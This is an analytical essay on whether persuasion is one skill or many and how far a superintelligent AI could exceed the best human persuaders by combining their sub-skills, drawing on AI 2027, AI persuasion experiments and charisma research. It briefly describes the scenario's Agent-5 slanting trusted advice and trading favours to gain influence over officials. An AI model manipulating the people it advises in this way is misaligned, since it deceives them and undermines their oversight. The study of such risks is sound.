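# Is persuasive skill one ability or many, and could a superintelligent AI combine every style?

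## The claim that one system could combine every persuasive style

Superpersuasion is persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the best human persuaders, though not necessarily the power to convince anyone of anything. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander briefly argues that a superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, could have this ability. He treats persuasion as an ordinary human skill that some people have more of than others, probably because they learn more from each social encounter, and he thinks it odd to expect a machine that can invent starships to fail at learning it. His examples of highly skilled humans are Bill Clinton for charm, Dominic Cummings (who ran Britain's 2016 campaign to leave the European Union) for strategy, Otto von Bismarck for Machiavellian statecraft, Steve Jobs as a slightly cultish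 guru, and Taylor Swift as a beloved celebrity. He then writes, "At the very least, a superintelligence can combine all of these skills."

Alexander also argues that nothing suggests the best human persuaders mark the upper limit of persuasion. He takes the bell-shaped distribution of charisma as a sign that people as charismatic as Clinton are rare draws from a large population, not people at a natural limit. He describes a scale that runs from the reader, through the coolest kid in a high school friend group and a really good salesman, to Jobs. He imagines an AI one, two or three steps beyond Jobs, rather than one that hypnotises people. He suggests that readers who would never have fallen for Jobs imagine someone they would have fallen for, perhaps a favourite writer.

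Either half of this claim could be true without the other. An AI might be more charming than Clinton but lack Bismarck's skill. Or it might only match the best human at each skill, yet outdo every person who ever lived because it has all of them. Alexander gives reasons to expect AI to surpass the best humans, but he spends only one sentence on combining their skills and doesn't argue for it, presumably because the idea seems too modest to need defending.

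Alexander wrote the post after working on *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, written as a story about the arrival of superintelligence. He had volunteered to rewrite the team's material in an engaging style, and in *Introducing AI 2027* he disclaims credit for the forecast itself. He warns that the opinions in the later post are his own. The team argued about whether to include superpersuasion and ended up "weakly predicting it's possible".

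In an appendix to the *AI 2027* scenario, the team say they are not claiming that a superintelligence could convince any human of anything, and they doubt that typing to a typical person would be enough to make that person betray their country. Agent-5, the superintelligence in the story, engages in ordinary corporate politics and lobbying. The team think the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist, though they portray it as much better than the best lobbyists.

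### Skill, style, charisma and assets

Clinton and Swift are on Alexander's list for different reasons. Part of what he calls persuasion consists of sub-skills that persuading people draws on, such as reading them, arguing, speaking well and bargaining. Cummings's talent was for planning a campaign that other people could front. A style, by contrast, is a recognisable way of persuading people, such as giving facts, telling stories, listening or showing confidence. People can adopt a style they have little skill in, for example by telling stories badly. Charisma is the power to influence and attract others through one's manner and presence, though researchers define it in different ways.

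Persuaders also benefit from assets that are not abilities. Bismarck had the Prussian state and its army behind him when he bargained. When Swift recommends something, she is speaking to millions of people who already adore her, and an AI that had learned to write exactly as she does would not have those fans. Combining the skills of these five people would therefore reproduce only part of what made them persuasive.

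An AI could acquire assets of its own. Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of senior officials because its advice is good, and only then begins to slant it and trade favours. One participant in the online discussion *What level of capabilities are we talking about here?* doubts that an AI would need to be very persuasive, since much of its influence would come from trust earned through visible success and from control over the information people receive. This may well be the more important route to influence in practice, but it has little bearing on whether styles combine. An official who follows an adviser with an excellent record is responding to the record, and might do the same if the adviser were charmless.

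### Three possibilities about people

How much an AI would gain by having everyone's persuasive skills depends on how much those skills occur together in people. If people who read others well also tend to argue, speak and bargain well, the most persuasive humans already have most of the combination. Someone like Clinton would then probably be a capable strategist too, and an AI with every skill might be only a little more persuasive than the best all-round human.

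If the sub-skills are instead nearly unrelated, a great bargainer is hardly more likely than anyone else to be a great speaker. Perhaps no one has ever been among the best at every sub-skill, and the headroom (the gap between the best human persuader and the best possible persuader) could be large for that reason alone.

The sub-skills might instead trade off against each other, and whether an AI could combine them would then depend on the source of the conflict. Some conflicts would come from the persuader's own limits. Someone who spends years learning to debate has less time to learn to listen, and a temperament that suits hard bargaining may suit comforting people badly. An AI could plausibly escape these limits, since it can practise far more than any person and can change its manner at will. Other conflicts would come from the reactions of the person being persuaded. If a run of statistics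 makes someone feel lectured, it spoils the effect of earlier warmth, no matter who is doing the persuading. Greater skill doesn't remove that kind of conflict, though a skilled persuader knows when to hold a style back.

The answer may differ from one pair of sub-skills to another. For example, reading people and listening to them might be closely related, while neither is related to public speaking.

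"Combine" is also ambiguous. It can mean blending several styles in one message or conversation with the same person. For example, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave an AI descriptions of seven persuasive strategies, including stirring emotion, making a concrete plan and anticipating regret, and let it use any or none of them as the conversation went along. Or it can mean switching styles between people or moments, as when a canvasser tells a story at one door and quotes figures at the next.

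Alexander doesn't say which he means. His remark about the favourite writer fits switching, because each reader gets the kind of persuader who would work on them. An AI could do this even if no two styles mixed well. But switching requires that people differ in what moves them and that the persuader can work out which style suits each person.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Famous careers are limited evidence about persuasive skill because it is hard to separate the skill from a person's other advantages. Nobody knows, for example, how far a less gifted negotiator would have got if he had also had Bismarck's army. Experiments study less momentous cases but allow cleaner comparisons.

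*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a design typical of recent work. Each persuadee rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. A web application then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, the persuadee rated the same position again.

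The people who had the neutral chat are the control group. Ratings can drift when someone answers the same question twice, and the researchers use the control group to measure this drift. Conversations are assigned at random, so the groups are alike on average at the start, and the researchers also adjust for each person's first rating. The persuasive effect is the remaining difference between the groups' final ratings. If both groups begin at an average of 40, and the control group ends at 41 and the other group at 49, the effect is 8 percentage points (pp). In this experiment, randomly recruited online workers with no preparation moved their partners by 4.7 pp.

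*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that additional training made AI models up to 51% more persuasive. This increase is relative to the effect the models already had, so an effect of 8 percentage points would grow to about 12, not 59.

The persuaders and persuadees in the 2026 dialogue experiment were strangers typing to each other, so fame, office, acquaintance, looks and tone of voice played no part. This helps isolate skill with words, but it is a poor test of much of what is on Alexander's list. He also imagines the AI on a video call, with the face of the most attractive person the viewer has ever seen.

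An attitude outcome, such as a rating on a scale, measures what people say they think, while a behavioural outcome measures what they do. In the petition experiments, persuadees could sign a real petition with their name and email address, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted them as signers only if they completed every step. In the larger of the two studies, the share who signed was 19.7 percentage points higher among people who had talked with a persuasive AI than in the control group.

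### Spread, correlation and the general factor

All of these figures are averages, so they don't measure how far the best persuaders stand above the rest. The usual measure of differences between individuals is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical individual lies from the average. If the individuals form a bell curve, about two-thirds fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

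Luck complicates the measurement because the online workers in the dialogue experiment held about eight conversations each, and someone who happened to meet eight open-minded partners would look gifted. Researchers therefore try to remove the variation due to chance and estimate the between-persuader spread, which is the standard deviation of persuaders' true effects. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated this spread at 0.7 pp when they pooled their different classes of human persuader. In a class with an average effect of 8 pp, about two-thirds of persuaders would then have true effects between 7.3 and 8.7 pp.

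Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they move in perfect step, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and below 0 one tends to be high when the other is low. In the first petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared fifteen versions of the AI persuader, made by combining five models with three kinds of instruction. The more people felt they had learned from a version, the more that version tended to change attitudes, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between a version's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing was 0.05, so knowing how well a version changed minds was almost no help in predicting how well it got signatures.

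If that held for human persuaders, what people usually call one ability would be at least two. But the evidence is thin. With only fifteen versions of an AI, the usual margin of error around 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to a little over 0.5. A second study, which compared eight strategies, gave 0.18, also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Results from versions of an AI also may not apply to people.

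When psychologists study more than two abilities, they measure the correlation between each pair and look for a pattern in the whole set. In intelligence testing, the standard example, people who do well on vocabulary tests tend to do well on number series and spatial puzzles too. Many psychologists explain this by inferring a general factor, a single underlying ability that contributes to all of the tests. Researchers can look for the same pattern in persuasion by testing the same people on reading faces, arguing, speaking and bargaining. Positive correlations throughout would fit a general factor, with sub-skills that go together. If the correlations were near zero, there would be no shared pattern for a general factor to explain. Negative correlations would suggest that people who gain in one sub-skill lose in another.

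A general factor is still an inference. Scores can rise together because one ability underlies them all, or because some people are more motivated, better educated or more practised at everything tested, and the correlations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. They also do not measure whether two styles conflict when used on the same person. Someone could score highly on separate tests of warmth and of argument even if the two work badly in the same conversation.

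## How the correlation between sub-skills sets the headroom

A person can be extraordinary overall without being extraordinary at any one thing. Schneider (2016), in *Why Are WJ IV Cluster Scores More Extreme Than the Average*, explains this to clinicians who wonder why two low scores on an intelligence test can produce a total lower than either. One of his examples is Hedy Lamarr, who starred in dozens of films and also patented inventions that later influenced mobile communications. She was not the greatest actress of her generation, and other women did more influential science, but almost nobody else succeeded in both fields. We can use the same arithmetic to estimate roughly how good the most persuasive person alive would be at each part of persuasion, and therefore how much a system could gain just by equalling the best human at every part.

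### Deriving the formula

Suppose persuasion draws on k sub-skills, each scored in standard deviations from the average, so an average person gets 0 on all of them. Suppose also that the scores follow bell curves, every pair of sub-skills has the same correlation r, and overall skill is the sum of the scores.

How widely people differ in overall skill then depends on r. When the sub-skills are unrelated, a person's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel, so most totals land near the middle. The more the sub-skills rise and fall together, the less they cancel and the more the totals spread out. This spread can be measured by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The textbook chapter *Composite Scores* states that the variance of a sum equals the sum of all the entries in the covariance matrix, a grid with each sub-skill's variance on the diagonal and a measure of how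 far two sub-skills vary together in every other cell. With scores in standard deviations, the k diagonal entries are 1 and the other k(k − 1) entries are r. The variance of overall skill is therefore k + k(k − 1)r, which equals k(1 + (k − 1)r).

Someone z standard deviations above average in overall skill has a total of z times the square root of that variance. Dividing by k gives that person's average score per sub-skill:

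z × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

The formula reproduces three figures that Schneider gives as examples. If someone scores 2 standard deviations below the mean on each of two tests, their total is 2.83 below when the tests are uncorrelated and 2.11 below when they correlate at 0.8. For seven tests with an average correlation of about 0.35, an average score 2 standard deviations below the mean gives a total about 3 below.

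With five unrelated sub-skills, the best person overall is only fairly good at each one. Someone who was average at four of them would need to be about 14 standard deviations above average on the fifth to match the best total among eight billion people, which effectively never happens. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* explains that getting pretty lucky on several factors is likelier than getting extremely lucky on one.

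### Five sub-skills and eight billion people

On a bell curve, about one person in eight billion scores more than 6.3 standard deviations above average, so the best person alive has a z of about 6.3. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander similarly puts both Usain Bolt's running and Clinton's charisma at about +6. A system that matched the best human on each of five sub-skills would score 6.3 on all of them.

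| Correlation between sub-skills | Best human's average per sub-skill | Shortfall from 6.3 | Combined system's overall skill, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 31.5 |
| 0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |

The best human's overall skill is 6.3 in every row. If the sub-skills are unrelated, the system is more than twice as far above average as that person, even though for each sub-skill some human is at least as good as the system. At a correlation of 0.5 its lead is much smaller, and at 1 it has none.

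If the correlation between sub-skills is below 1, an AI that combined the best of each could have some lead over the best human persuader, because the person who is best at one sub-skill is rarely the best at another. *Why the tails come apart* gives the example of basketball, where height helps a lot but the best players are not the tallest.

The system could outscore every human overall without excelling at all five sub-skills. Suppose it matched the best human in each of three sub-skills and was average in the other two. Its total would be 18.9. The highest human total would be 14.1 if the sub-skills were unrelated, the same 18.9 if their correlation were 0.2, and 24.4 if it were 0.5.

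Nobody has measured a persuader at 6.3 standard deviations, and real skills may not follow a bell curve that far out. The pattern in the table is more reliable than its individual numbers. If only a million people have ever practised persuasion seriously, the best of them would be at about 4.75 instead of 6.3, and every figure in the table would shrink by the same proportion.

The formula also holds when the correlations are unequal, with their average in place of r, because the sum of the grid depends only on that average. The best human would then tend to score higher on the sub-skills most strongly correlated with the others.

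Headroom also depends on the number of sub-skills. If they are unrelated, the best human averages 4.5 on each of two but only 2.0 on each of ten. But dividing persuasion more finely doesn't necessarily create headroom, because splitting public speaking into diction, pace and volume, for example, would probably add sub-skills that correlate strongly and so raise the average correlation. When the correlation r is positive, the best human's average never falls below z × √r, however many sub-skills there are. This minimum is 2.8 when r is 0.2.

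### How negative the correlations can be

Three sub-skills cannot all be perfect opposites of one another, though two can. If people who argue badly tend to be good at both listening and bargaining, then listening and bargaining will tend to go together.

A variance can't be negative, so the term 1 + (k − 1)r in the variance formula can't be either, which means r can't fall below −1/(k − 1). *A New Method for Generating Random Correlation Matrices* (2022) gives the same limit. The limit is −0.5 for three sub-skills and −0.25 for five. At exactly −0.25, five sub-skills would give everyone the same overall skill and people would differ only in their mix of strengths, so there would be no best persuader to compare a system with. The 31.5 in the table is so large because its correlation of −0.2 is close to this limit. People then differ so little in overall skill that the standard deviation is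 a very small unit, so the large number doesn't indicate godlike ability.

A single pair of sub-skills can still have a strong negative correlation. Five sub-skills make ten pairs. If hard bargaining and comforting people correlated at −0.8 and the other nine pairs at 0, the average correlation would be −0.08. The best human would then average 2.3 per sub-skill instead of 2.8.

The formula uses the correlation r across the whole population, so an estimate from a selected group can be misleading. Suppose a college admits applicants with about the same total score. Its students with the best mathematics scores will tend to have worse verbal scores, although the two go together among people in general. *Performance trade offs and individual quality* warns that research on athletes has the same problem, because discarding all but the top performers produces a negative correlation even where no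 real trade-off exists. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, argue that samples of experts often hide real relationships between traits and skill for a similar reason. A study of only champion debaters could therefore make persuasive sub-skills look less related than they are, and the headroom look larger.

Adjusting for general ability causes a related problem. If a researcher takes five equally correlated sub-skills and subtracts each person's own average from their scores, the remainders correlate at exactly −0.25, whatever r was to begin with. The remainders show which sub-skills a person is relatively good at, but they can't be used to estimate how good the best all-round persuader is.

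### If the sub-skills do not simply add up

When we add the scores, we assume that a gain in warmth helps a brilliant arguer as much as a very poor one. This assumption is convenient but probably not quite true.

Some parts of persuasion look more like a series of steps that must all succeed. A canvasser has to get a hearing, be understood and then be believed. If each step works half the time, the canvasser persuades one person in eight, and if each works nine times in ten, almost three in four. The sub-skills multiply in this case, so their logarithms add. If those logarithms follow bell curves, the same formula applies to them, and the system's lead becomes a ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra standard deviation on any of the five sub-skills makes a persuader 5% more effective. The combined system would then be about 2.3 times as effective as the best human if the correlation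 between sub-skills were 0, and 1.4 times if it were 0.5.

In a more extreme case, the weakest sub-skill alone decides the result. *Entrepreneurship* (Lazear, 2002) applies this idea to careers in a model with two skills. A specialist's income equals the higher skill, while an entrepreneur's equals the lower skill multiplied by λ, the market value of entrepreneurial talent. Lazear compares a student who scored 800 and 400 on the two halves of a college entrance test with one who scored 600 on both. The balanced student does better as an entrepreneur whenever λ exceeds 1, but the lopsided student does so only when λ exceeds 2. Lazear expects few artists to run their own studios, because artistic talent seldom comes with business talent, but expects many insurance agents to run their own agencies. Among Stanford business graduates, he found that the best predictor of having founded a business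 was the number of different roles a person had held.

This is evidence about business, though a party leader who must debate, bargain and comfort the bereaved might be in a similar position. If persuasive skill depended only on the weakest of five sub-skills, the best of eight billion people would score about 2.3 on their weakest at a correlation of 0 and about 4.4 at 0.5. Both figures are lower than the corresponding averages in the table, so the headroom would be somewhat larger. Few people are good at several things at once, even by less extreme standards. Gignac estimates in *The number of exceptional people* that fewer than 85 people in a million are exceptional in intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability together.

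Lazear's specialist represents the opposite case, in which only the best sub-skill counts. If one style worked on everybody, combining styles would add nothing. The best human persuader would be whoever was best at that style, and the system would only match that person.

The result changes if different people respond to different styles. Suppose each of five styles works only on a different fifth of the public. A persuader's average effect across the public then depends on the average of their five scores, which the table shows. A specialist who scores 6.3 on one style and 0 on the rest averages 1.3, while the system gets 6.3 with everyone, provided it can tell which style each person needs. Switching styles can therefore help as much as blending them, even though each person encounters only one.

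Two other departures from simple addition would reduce the headroom. Sub-skills may substitute for each other. For example, charm and patience may get a persuader the same hearing, so someone who already has one gains little from the other. Returns may also flatten. Reading a face perfectly may be hardly more useful than reading it very well. If skill above 3 standard deviations made no difference to persuadees on any sub-skill, and the sub-skills were unrelated, the best human's average shortfall would be between 0.2 and 0.7 standard deviations instead of 3.5. So low correlations alone don't establish that there is a lot of headroom.

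### From standard deviations to percentage points

The between-persuader spread measures how many percentage points of persuasive effect correspond to one standard deviation of overall skill, which could be many or almost none.

If persuaders differ with a spread of 0.7 pp, which is Hackenburg and colleagues' pooled estimate, the best of eight billion people would be 4.4 pp more persuasive than the average persuader. The combined system would beat that person by a further 5.5 pp if the sub-skills were unrelated, 2.9 pp at a correlation of 0.2, and 1.3 pp at 0.5. If the spread were 3 pp, the lead would be 5.5 pp even at a correlation of 0.5. Whether the headroom matters in practice therefore depends on the spread as well as the correlation.

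These conversions are crude because they extend a straight line from ordinary persuaders to a system 8 to 14 standard deviations above the average, where nobody has any data. The 0.7 comes from typed conversations between strangers, in which some sub-skills hardly matter, and the spread might be larger in a setting that drew on more of them. On the other hand, someone who already rates their agreement at 90 out of 100 can't move up by more than 10 points.

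### Limits of the persuader and conflicts in the audience

So far the correlation describes people, and we have assumed that a system scores 6.3 on every sub-skill regardless of it. That assumption is reasonable if sub-skills trade off because of human limits that an AI could plausibly escape, such as practice time and temperament. The body is another limit. A face and voice that hold a crowd's attention may be less good at putting a nervous person at ease, but an AI on a video call could change both. These limits lower the correlation among humans, which lowers the best human's scores and increases the headroom. Training might create other conflicts in an AI, for example if practising one style made it worse at another, but a system that had overcome them would keep the full advantage.

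When two styles conflict in their effect on the audience, by contrast, people gain less from having both skills, so the headroom is smaller. The conflict may not show up in the correlations, since people can be good at two styles that weaken each other when combined. Suppose warmth alone moves someone by 4 percentage points and argument alone also moves them by 4. Together they might move the person by 8 points, or by 5 if they partly clash. If the combination would move them by only 3, a sensible persuader would use just one style, and the second skill would add nothing in that conversation.

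Markets offer a useful comparison, because products that span several categories often do worse than specialised ones. Hsu, Hannan and Kocak (2007), in *A Formal Theory of Multiple Category Memberships and Two Empirical Tests*, give two reasons for this. A producer who spans categories may be less able to serve each category's audience well. Audiences also use categories to make sense of products, and may find a hybrid unappealing because it fits none of them. Using data on eBay auctions and American feature films, they conclude that both contribute. Greater ability would help a producer serve each audience, but it would not necessarily make a hybrid more appealing to people who use categories to judge it.

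Leung and Sharkey (2009), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, use a natural experiment on a peer-to-peer lending website to isolate the audience's role. They find that people can value someone less when they perceive that person as spanning categories, regardless of the person's underlying quality. This shows that an audience can penalise a mixture even when its parts are no worse. However, a lending site is very different from a persuasive conversation, and the study doesn't establish that warmth and argument clash.

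An AI could avoid some penalties of this kind by showing each person a single style. Reputation makes that harder for humans. A politician famous for ferocity can't easily be gentle with a voter who has seen the speeches. An AI could meet every voter under a different name and with no history, but if voters knew that the same system was behind all the names, its reputation would limit it too.

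## Whether charisma is one trait or several

Alexander places Clinton's charisma on a single bell curve, as if it were one quantity like height. If charisma is one quantity, an AI would gain little by combining its parts. Psychologists have measured charisma since the 1980s, and most of their questionnaires divide it into parts. It is hard to establish how closely these parts correlate because much of the data is people's opinions of themselves or of someone they already know.

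The sociologist Max Weber took the word "charisma" from the Greek for "gift" and applied it to leaders who seemed to have superhuman, or at least exceptional, powers. Later psychologists kept the idea of unusual influence but studied it in ordinary workplaces. Defining charisma by influence is circular, though. If a manager counts as charismatic because her staff are devoted to her, we learn nothing from finding that charismatic managers have devoted staff. In *Just Words?*, Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to psychologists' usual method of measuring charisma by asking people for their impressions of a leader. They add that an unmeasured cause may produce both the impression and the devotion. A leader's past success, for example, could do this.

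### Questionnaires that divide charisma into parts

Tskhay, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Charisma in Everyday Life*, study charisma outside leadership and divide it into influence, the ability to guide others, and affability, the ability to make others feel comfortable. According to *Assessment of the factorial and criterion validity of the General Charisma Inventory*, a study of Spanish speakers, their questionnaire began with 408 descriptions from the public. The team sorted these into 100 categories, then cut them to 40 items, then 10, and finally six. SkillsYouNeed's *What is Charisma?* reprints the six. In three, people report whether they have a presence in a room, can influence others and know how to lead a group. In the other three, they report whether they make people comfortable, smile often and can get along with anyone.

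The researchers used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together, and the answers formed two clusters, influence and affability. The two are therefore not the same thing, but they could still be strongly correlated, as height and weight are.

Tskhay and colleagues also collected ratings from people who knew the participants and from groups whose members rated one another. In another test, strangers listened to recordings of participants making arguments and rated how persuasive they sounded. The British Psychological Society reports that people who scored high on influence sounded more persuasive when the arguments were weak. Affability made women sound more persuasive but made no difference for men. This is some evidence that influence and affability work differently, but the strangers rated only how persuasive the recordings sounded, and a recording can sound persuasive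 without changing the listener's mind.

The Social Skills Inventory, an older questionnaire by the psychologist Ronald Riggio, makes finer distinctions. It asks people how well they express themselves, read others and control their own behaviour. Each skill is scored once for emotions and once for words and social roles, which gives six scales. Riggio regards charisma as a combination of these skills. Two of them might well conflict, since people who show every feeling may find it hard to hide one. But people rate themselves, and someone who overrates their social skills will probably do so on every scale.

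The Political Skill Inventory, developed by the management researcher Gerald Ferris and colleagues, comes closest to measuring the sub-skills of persuasion. It measures the ability to understand people at work and to use that understanding to influence them. QIC-WD's *Political Skill*, a summary of the research, says the inventory has 18 items covering four dimensions, which are social astuteness, interpersonal influence, networking ability and apparent sincerity. Early studies supported the four dimensions but used only self-reports. In *Political skill construct and criterion-related validation*, Ferris and colleagues (2008) added reports from other people and tested whether one broader factor underlies all four.

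The four dimensions don't seem to predict success about equally well, as they should if they all measured one ability. In a sample of 191 employees, *Career success implications of political skill* found that networking ability accounted for most of the link between political skill and career outcomes. In Snell's study of 199 managers, which used a five-dimension version, only image management and interpersonal influence were important predictors of managers' effectiveness. However, career success is a loose test of persuasion, since networking can get someone a job without changing anyone's mind.

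Oreg and Sverdlik (2014), in *Source personality and persuasiveness*, put 95 people through sets of two-person debates and compared their persuasiveness with their scores on the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. People high in extraversion or openness to experience were more persuasive, while people high in neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and low mood, were less persuasive. In a second experiment with 148 people, Oreg and Sverdlik also varied how involved people were in the issue, and most of these results reappeared only when involvement was low.

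At least three traits help people persuade others, and they are only modestly correlated. Few people are extremely outgoing, curious and calm at once. But these are traits, not skills, and their advantage seems to fade when people care about the issue, which is when persuading them would matter most.

### Charisma as a set of signals

A rival approach starts from what charismatic people do. Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti (2011), in *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, define charisma as symbolic influence with emotional and ideological roots, and they list twelve signals that produce it. Nine are verbal:

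- metaphors
- stories and anecdotes
- contrasts
- lists
- rhetorical questions
- moral conviction
- putting the group's feelings into words
- setting high goals
- expressing confidence that people can reach them

The other three signals are gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice. A coder can check a speech for these signals without knowing whether anyone admired the speaker, which avoids the circularity of defining charisma by the admiration it produces.

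The researchers first tested whether managers could learn the signals. They randomly assigned 34 middle managers at a large Swiss company either to training or to a control group that was trained later. The training consisted of a five-hour workshop, feedback and a coaching call. About ten co-workers rated each manager's charisma before the training and three months after it. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rose from 2.46 to 2.99 in the trained group, but it also rose from 2.49 to 2.88 in the control group. After adjusting for the earlier ratings and other factors, the researchers estimated the effect of training at 0.47 standard deviations. Without those adjustments, the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

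In the second study, 41 business students gave a four-minute speech announcing an unpopular decision, took 20 hours of training, and gave the speech again six weeks after the first. The share of the twelve signals they used rose from 24% to 48%. The study had no control group, so the researchers also scored skills they hadn't taught, such as clear pronunciation and logical structure. These improved too, presumably through practice. After subtracting that improvement, the researchers estimated that training had raised the use of signals by 0.75 standard deviations.

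The two results average 0.62, but the first measures what co-workers thought of the managers and the second measures what the students did. The ratings that 135 other students gave the speeches are more useful. When a speaker used one standard deviation more of the signals, these students rated the speaker about 0.49 standard deviations more leader-like, 0.37 more influential and 0.25 more trustworthy.

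*Just Words?* measured how charisma affects behaviour. Temporary workers prepared envelopes for a hospital's fundraising campaign after hearing one of two motivational speeches. The same actor gave both speeches, which were similar in content and length, but one had more charismatic signals. Workers who heard the more charismatic speech produced about 17% more than those who heard the other. Paying workers by results raised output by about 20%.

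In laboratory experiments, Antonakis and colleagues showed people a filmed speech and then had them play a game in which four players each chose how much to put into a common fund. A charismatic speech raised contributions by about 19% when people watched it together, but the effect was weaker when they watched alone.

Other researchers have had less success with filmed speeches. *Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance* describes two attempts to repeat the envelope experiment using video. In the first, with 118 people, payment by results raised output but the charismatic speech didn't. For the second, the researchers recruited 274 people and chose a charity closer to the workers' values, in case a mismatch had caused the failure. In a 2022 doctoral dissertation, Hausfeld cites their work as evidence that charisma can improve performance, but describes the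 wider results for video or online speeches as mixed.

Hausfeld's own four experiments, with 1,004 people in total, found that charismatic speaking had very little effect. Participants watched a man or a woman give either a charismatic or a standard speech for Feeding America, an American food charity. Two coders counted 33 and 45 signals in the charismatic version and 1 and 12 in the standard one. The charismatic version raised ratings of the speaker's influence by 0.22 standard deviations and of trustworthiness by 0.06. Participants could also give away some or all of a $2 bonus, and the charismatic version had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

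### Do the signals add up?

In all of these experiments, the charismatic speech differs from the standard one in many signals at once, so the results can't show how much a metaphor adds to a speech that already has stories and gestures. Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti score a speech by counting how many of the twelve signals it contains. They treat the signals as parts that make up charisma rather than effects of one underlying trait, and did not expect them to occur together. One leader might rely on stories and moral conviction, and another on contrasts and an expressive face.

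The signals do seem to be nearly unrelated. The researchers report an internal consistency of 0.63. This figure depends on the number of items and their average correlation, so for twelve items it implies an average correlation of only about 0.12. Even this is probably too high, because the training raised many signals together. The spread of scores before training also suggests that the signals were only weakly related. The standard deviation of students' totals was 13 percentage points, and it would have been at most about 12 if the signals had been completely unrelated.

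*Just Words?* gives a much higher correlation, 0.48, between the use of verbal and non-verbal signals. The two figures are closer than they appear, because totals correlate more strongly than the items in them when the variation specific to each item partly cancels out. If every pair of signals correlated at 0.16, the totals for nine verbal signals and three non-verbal ones would correlate at about 0.48.

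If we put twelve sub-skills and a correlation of 0.12 into the earlier formula, the best overall of eight billion people would average only 2.8 standard deviations on each sub-skill, far below the 6.3 of the best person on any one of them. This gap is weak evidence of a lot of headroom, because the signals are poor stand-ins for sub-skills. They are techniques that a coder marks as present or absent, and 20 hours of teaching doubled their use. A speech that already has four good metaphors and a story may also gain little from a rhetorical question.

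Using more signals may not bring steadily better results. *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, describes Klüser and colleagues' 2026 replication of the training research. Training again increased the use of signals and generally improved followers' ratings of the leaders, but the researchers did not find a linear effect on every outcome. A leader may also have too much charisma. BI Norwegian Business School (2021) notes that moderately charismatic leaders are sometimes rated more effective than very charismatic ones.

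### Halo effects and noisy ratings

People who like someone tend to rate that person highly on everything. This halo effect can make separate qualities look like one. Hausfeld's dissertation was about something else, but its data provide an unusually clear example. Participants each watched one of two actors give one of two versions of the same speech. Their ratings of the speaker's likeability, trustworthiness, competence and influence correlated with one another at between 0.58 and 0.81. Which version and actor they saw explained less than 2% of the variation in how leader-like they found the speaker. Almost all the variation came from the raters, some of whom were more impressed than others. In a study of many different speakers, we might have taken the same correlations to mean that these qualities nearly always go together in people.

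The same ratings correlated with donating at only 0.10 to 0.20, so a favourable impression was a poor predictor of whether the speaker had persuaded anyone to donate.

A halo effect can form quickly. *Perceptions of charisma from thin slices of behavior predict leadership prototypicality judgments* found that ratings of charisma from silent clips lasting 5 to 30 seconds predicted how leader-like speakers seemed in a 60-second clip with sound. Viewers may have picked up something real about the speakers from the short clips, or they may have been impressed by the same attractive face both times. Self-reports have a similar problem, because a confident person may claim every skill on the list. Ability tests avoid this problem by scoring what people can do.

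Unreliable measurement has the opposite effect and makes two qualities look less correlated than they are. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. The observed correlation between two qualities equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti cite estimates that one subordinate's rating of a leader captures 17% of the true variance, while the average of at least six raters in different positions captures about 68%.

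Suppose the true correlation between influence and affability is 0.5. If one subordinate rated each manager's influence and another rated affability, the observed correlation would be only about 0.09. With two separate panels of six, it would be about 0.34. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two ratings' reliabilities. But if the same person rated both qualities, the correction would magnify the halo effect along with the real correlation.

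### A plausible range for r

The evidence on charisma is consistent with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.5 between broad sub-skills. The lower figure comes from single signals, which are probably less closely related than whole sub-skills. The upper figure comes from the totals for verbal and non-verbal signals. The true value could be somewhat higher, since coders' mistakes shrink correlations. The correlations of 0.58 to 0.81 in Hausfeld's ratings are no reason to raise the estimate, because they come from the raters. Nothing here suggests that the average correlation is negative, though particular pairs, such as showing emotions and hiding them, might be negatively correlated.

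This range leaves the size of the combined system's lead over the best human uncertain. Assuming, as before, five sub-skills and a spread of 0.7 pp, the lead would be about 3.9 pp at a correlation of 0.1, roughly three times the lead at 0.5.

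## Whether good persuaders are good at every part of persuasion

Psychologists have tested the ability to read other people far more than the other sub-skills of persuasion. Unlike the charisma questionnaires, their tests have right answers and don't rely on test-takers' opinions of themselves. In the Geneva Emotion Recognition Test, people watch short clips of actors speaking a meaningless sentence and choose which of 14 emotions each actor is showing. In other tests, people judge whether a stranger is lying or how outgoing a stranger is, and researchers compare their judgements with the facts or with the stranger's own answers.

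### Reading people

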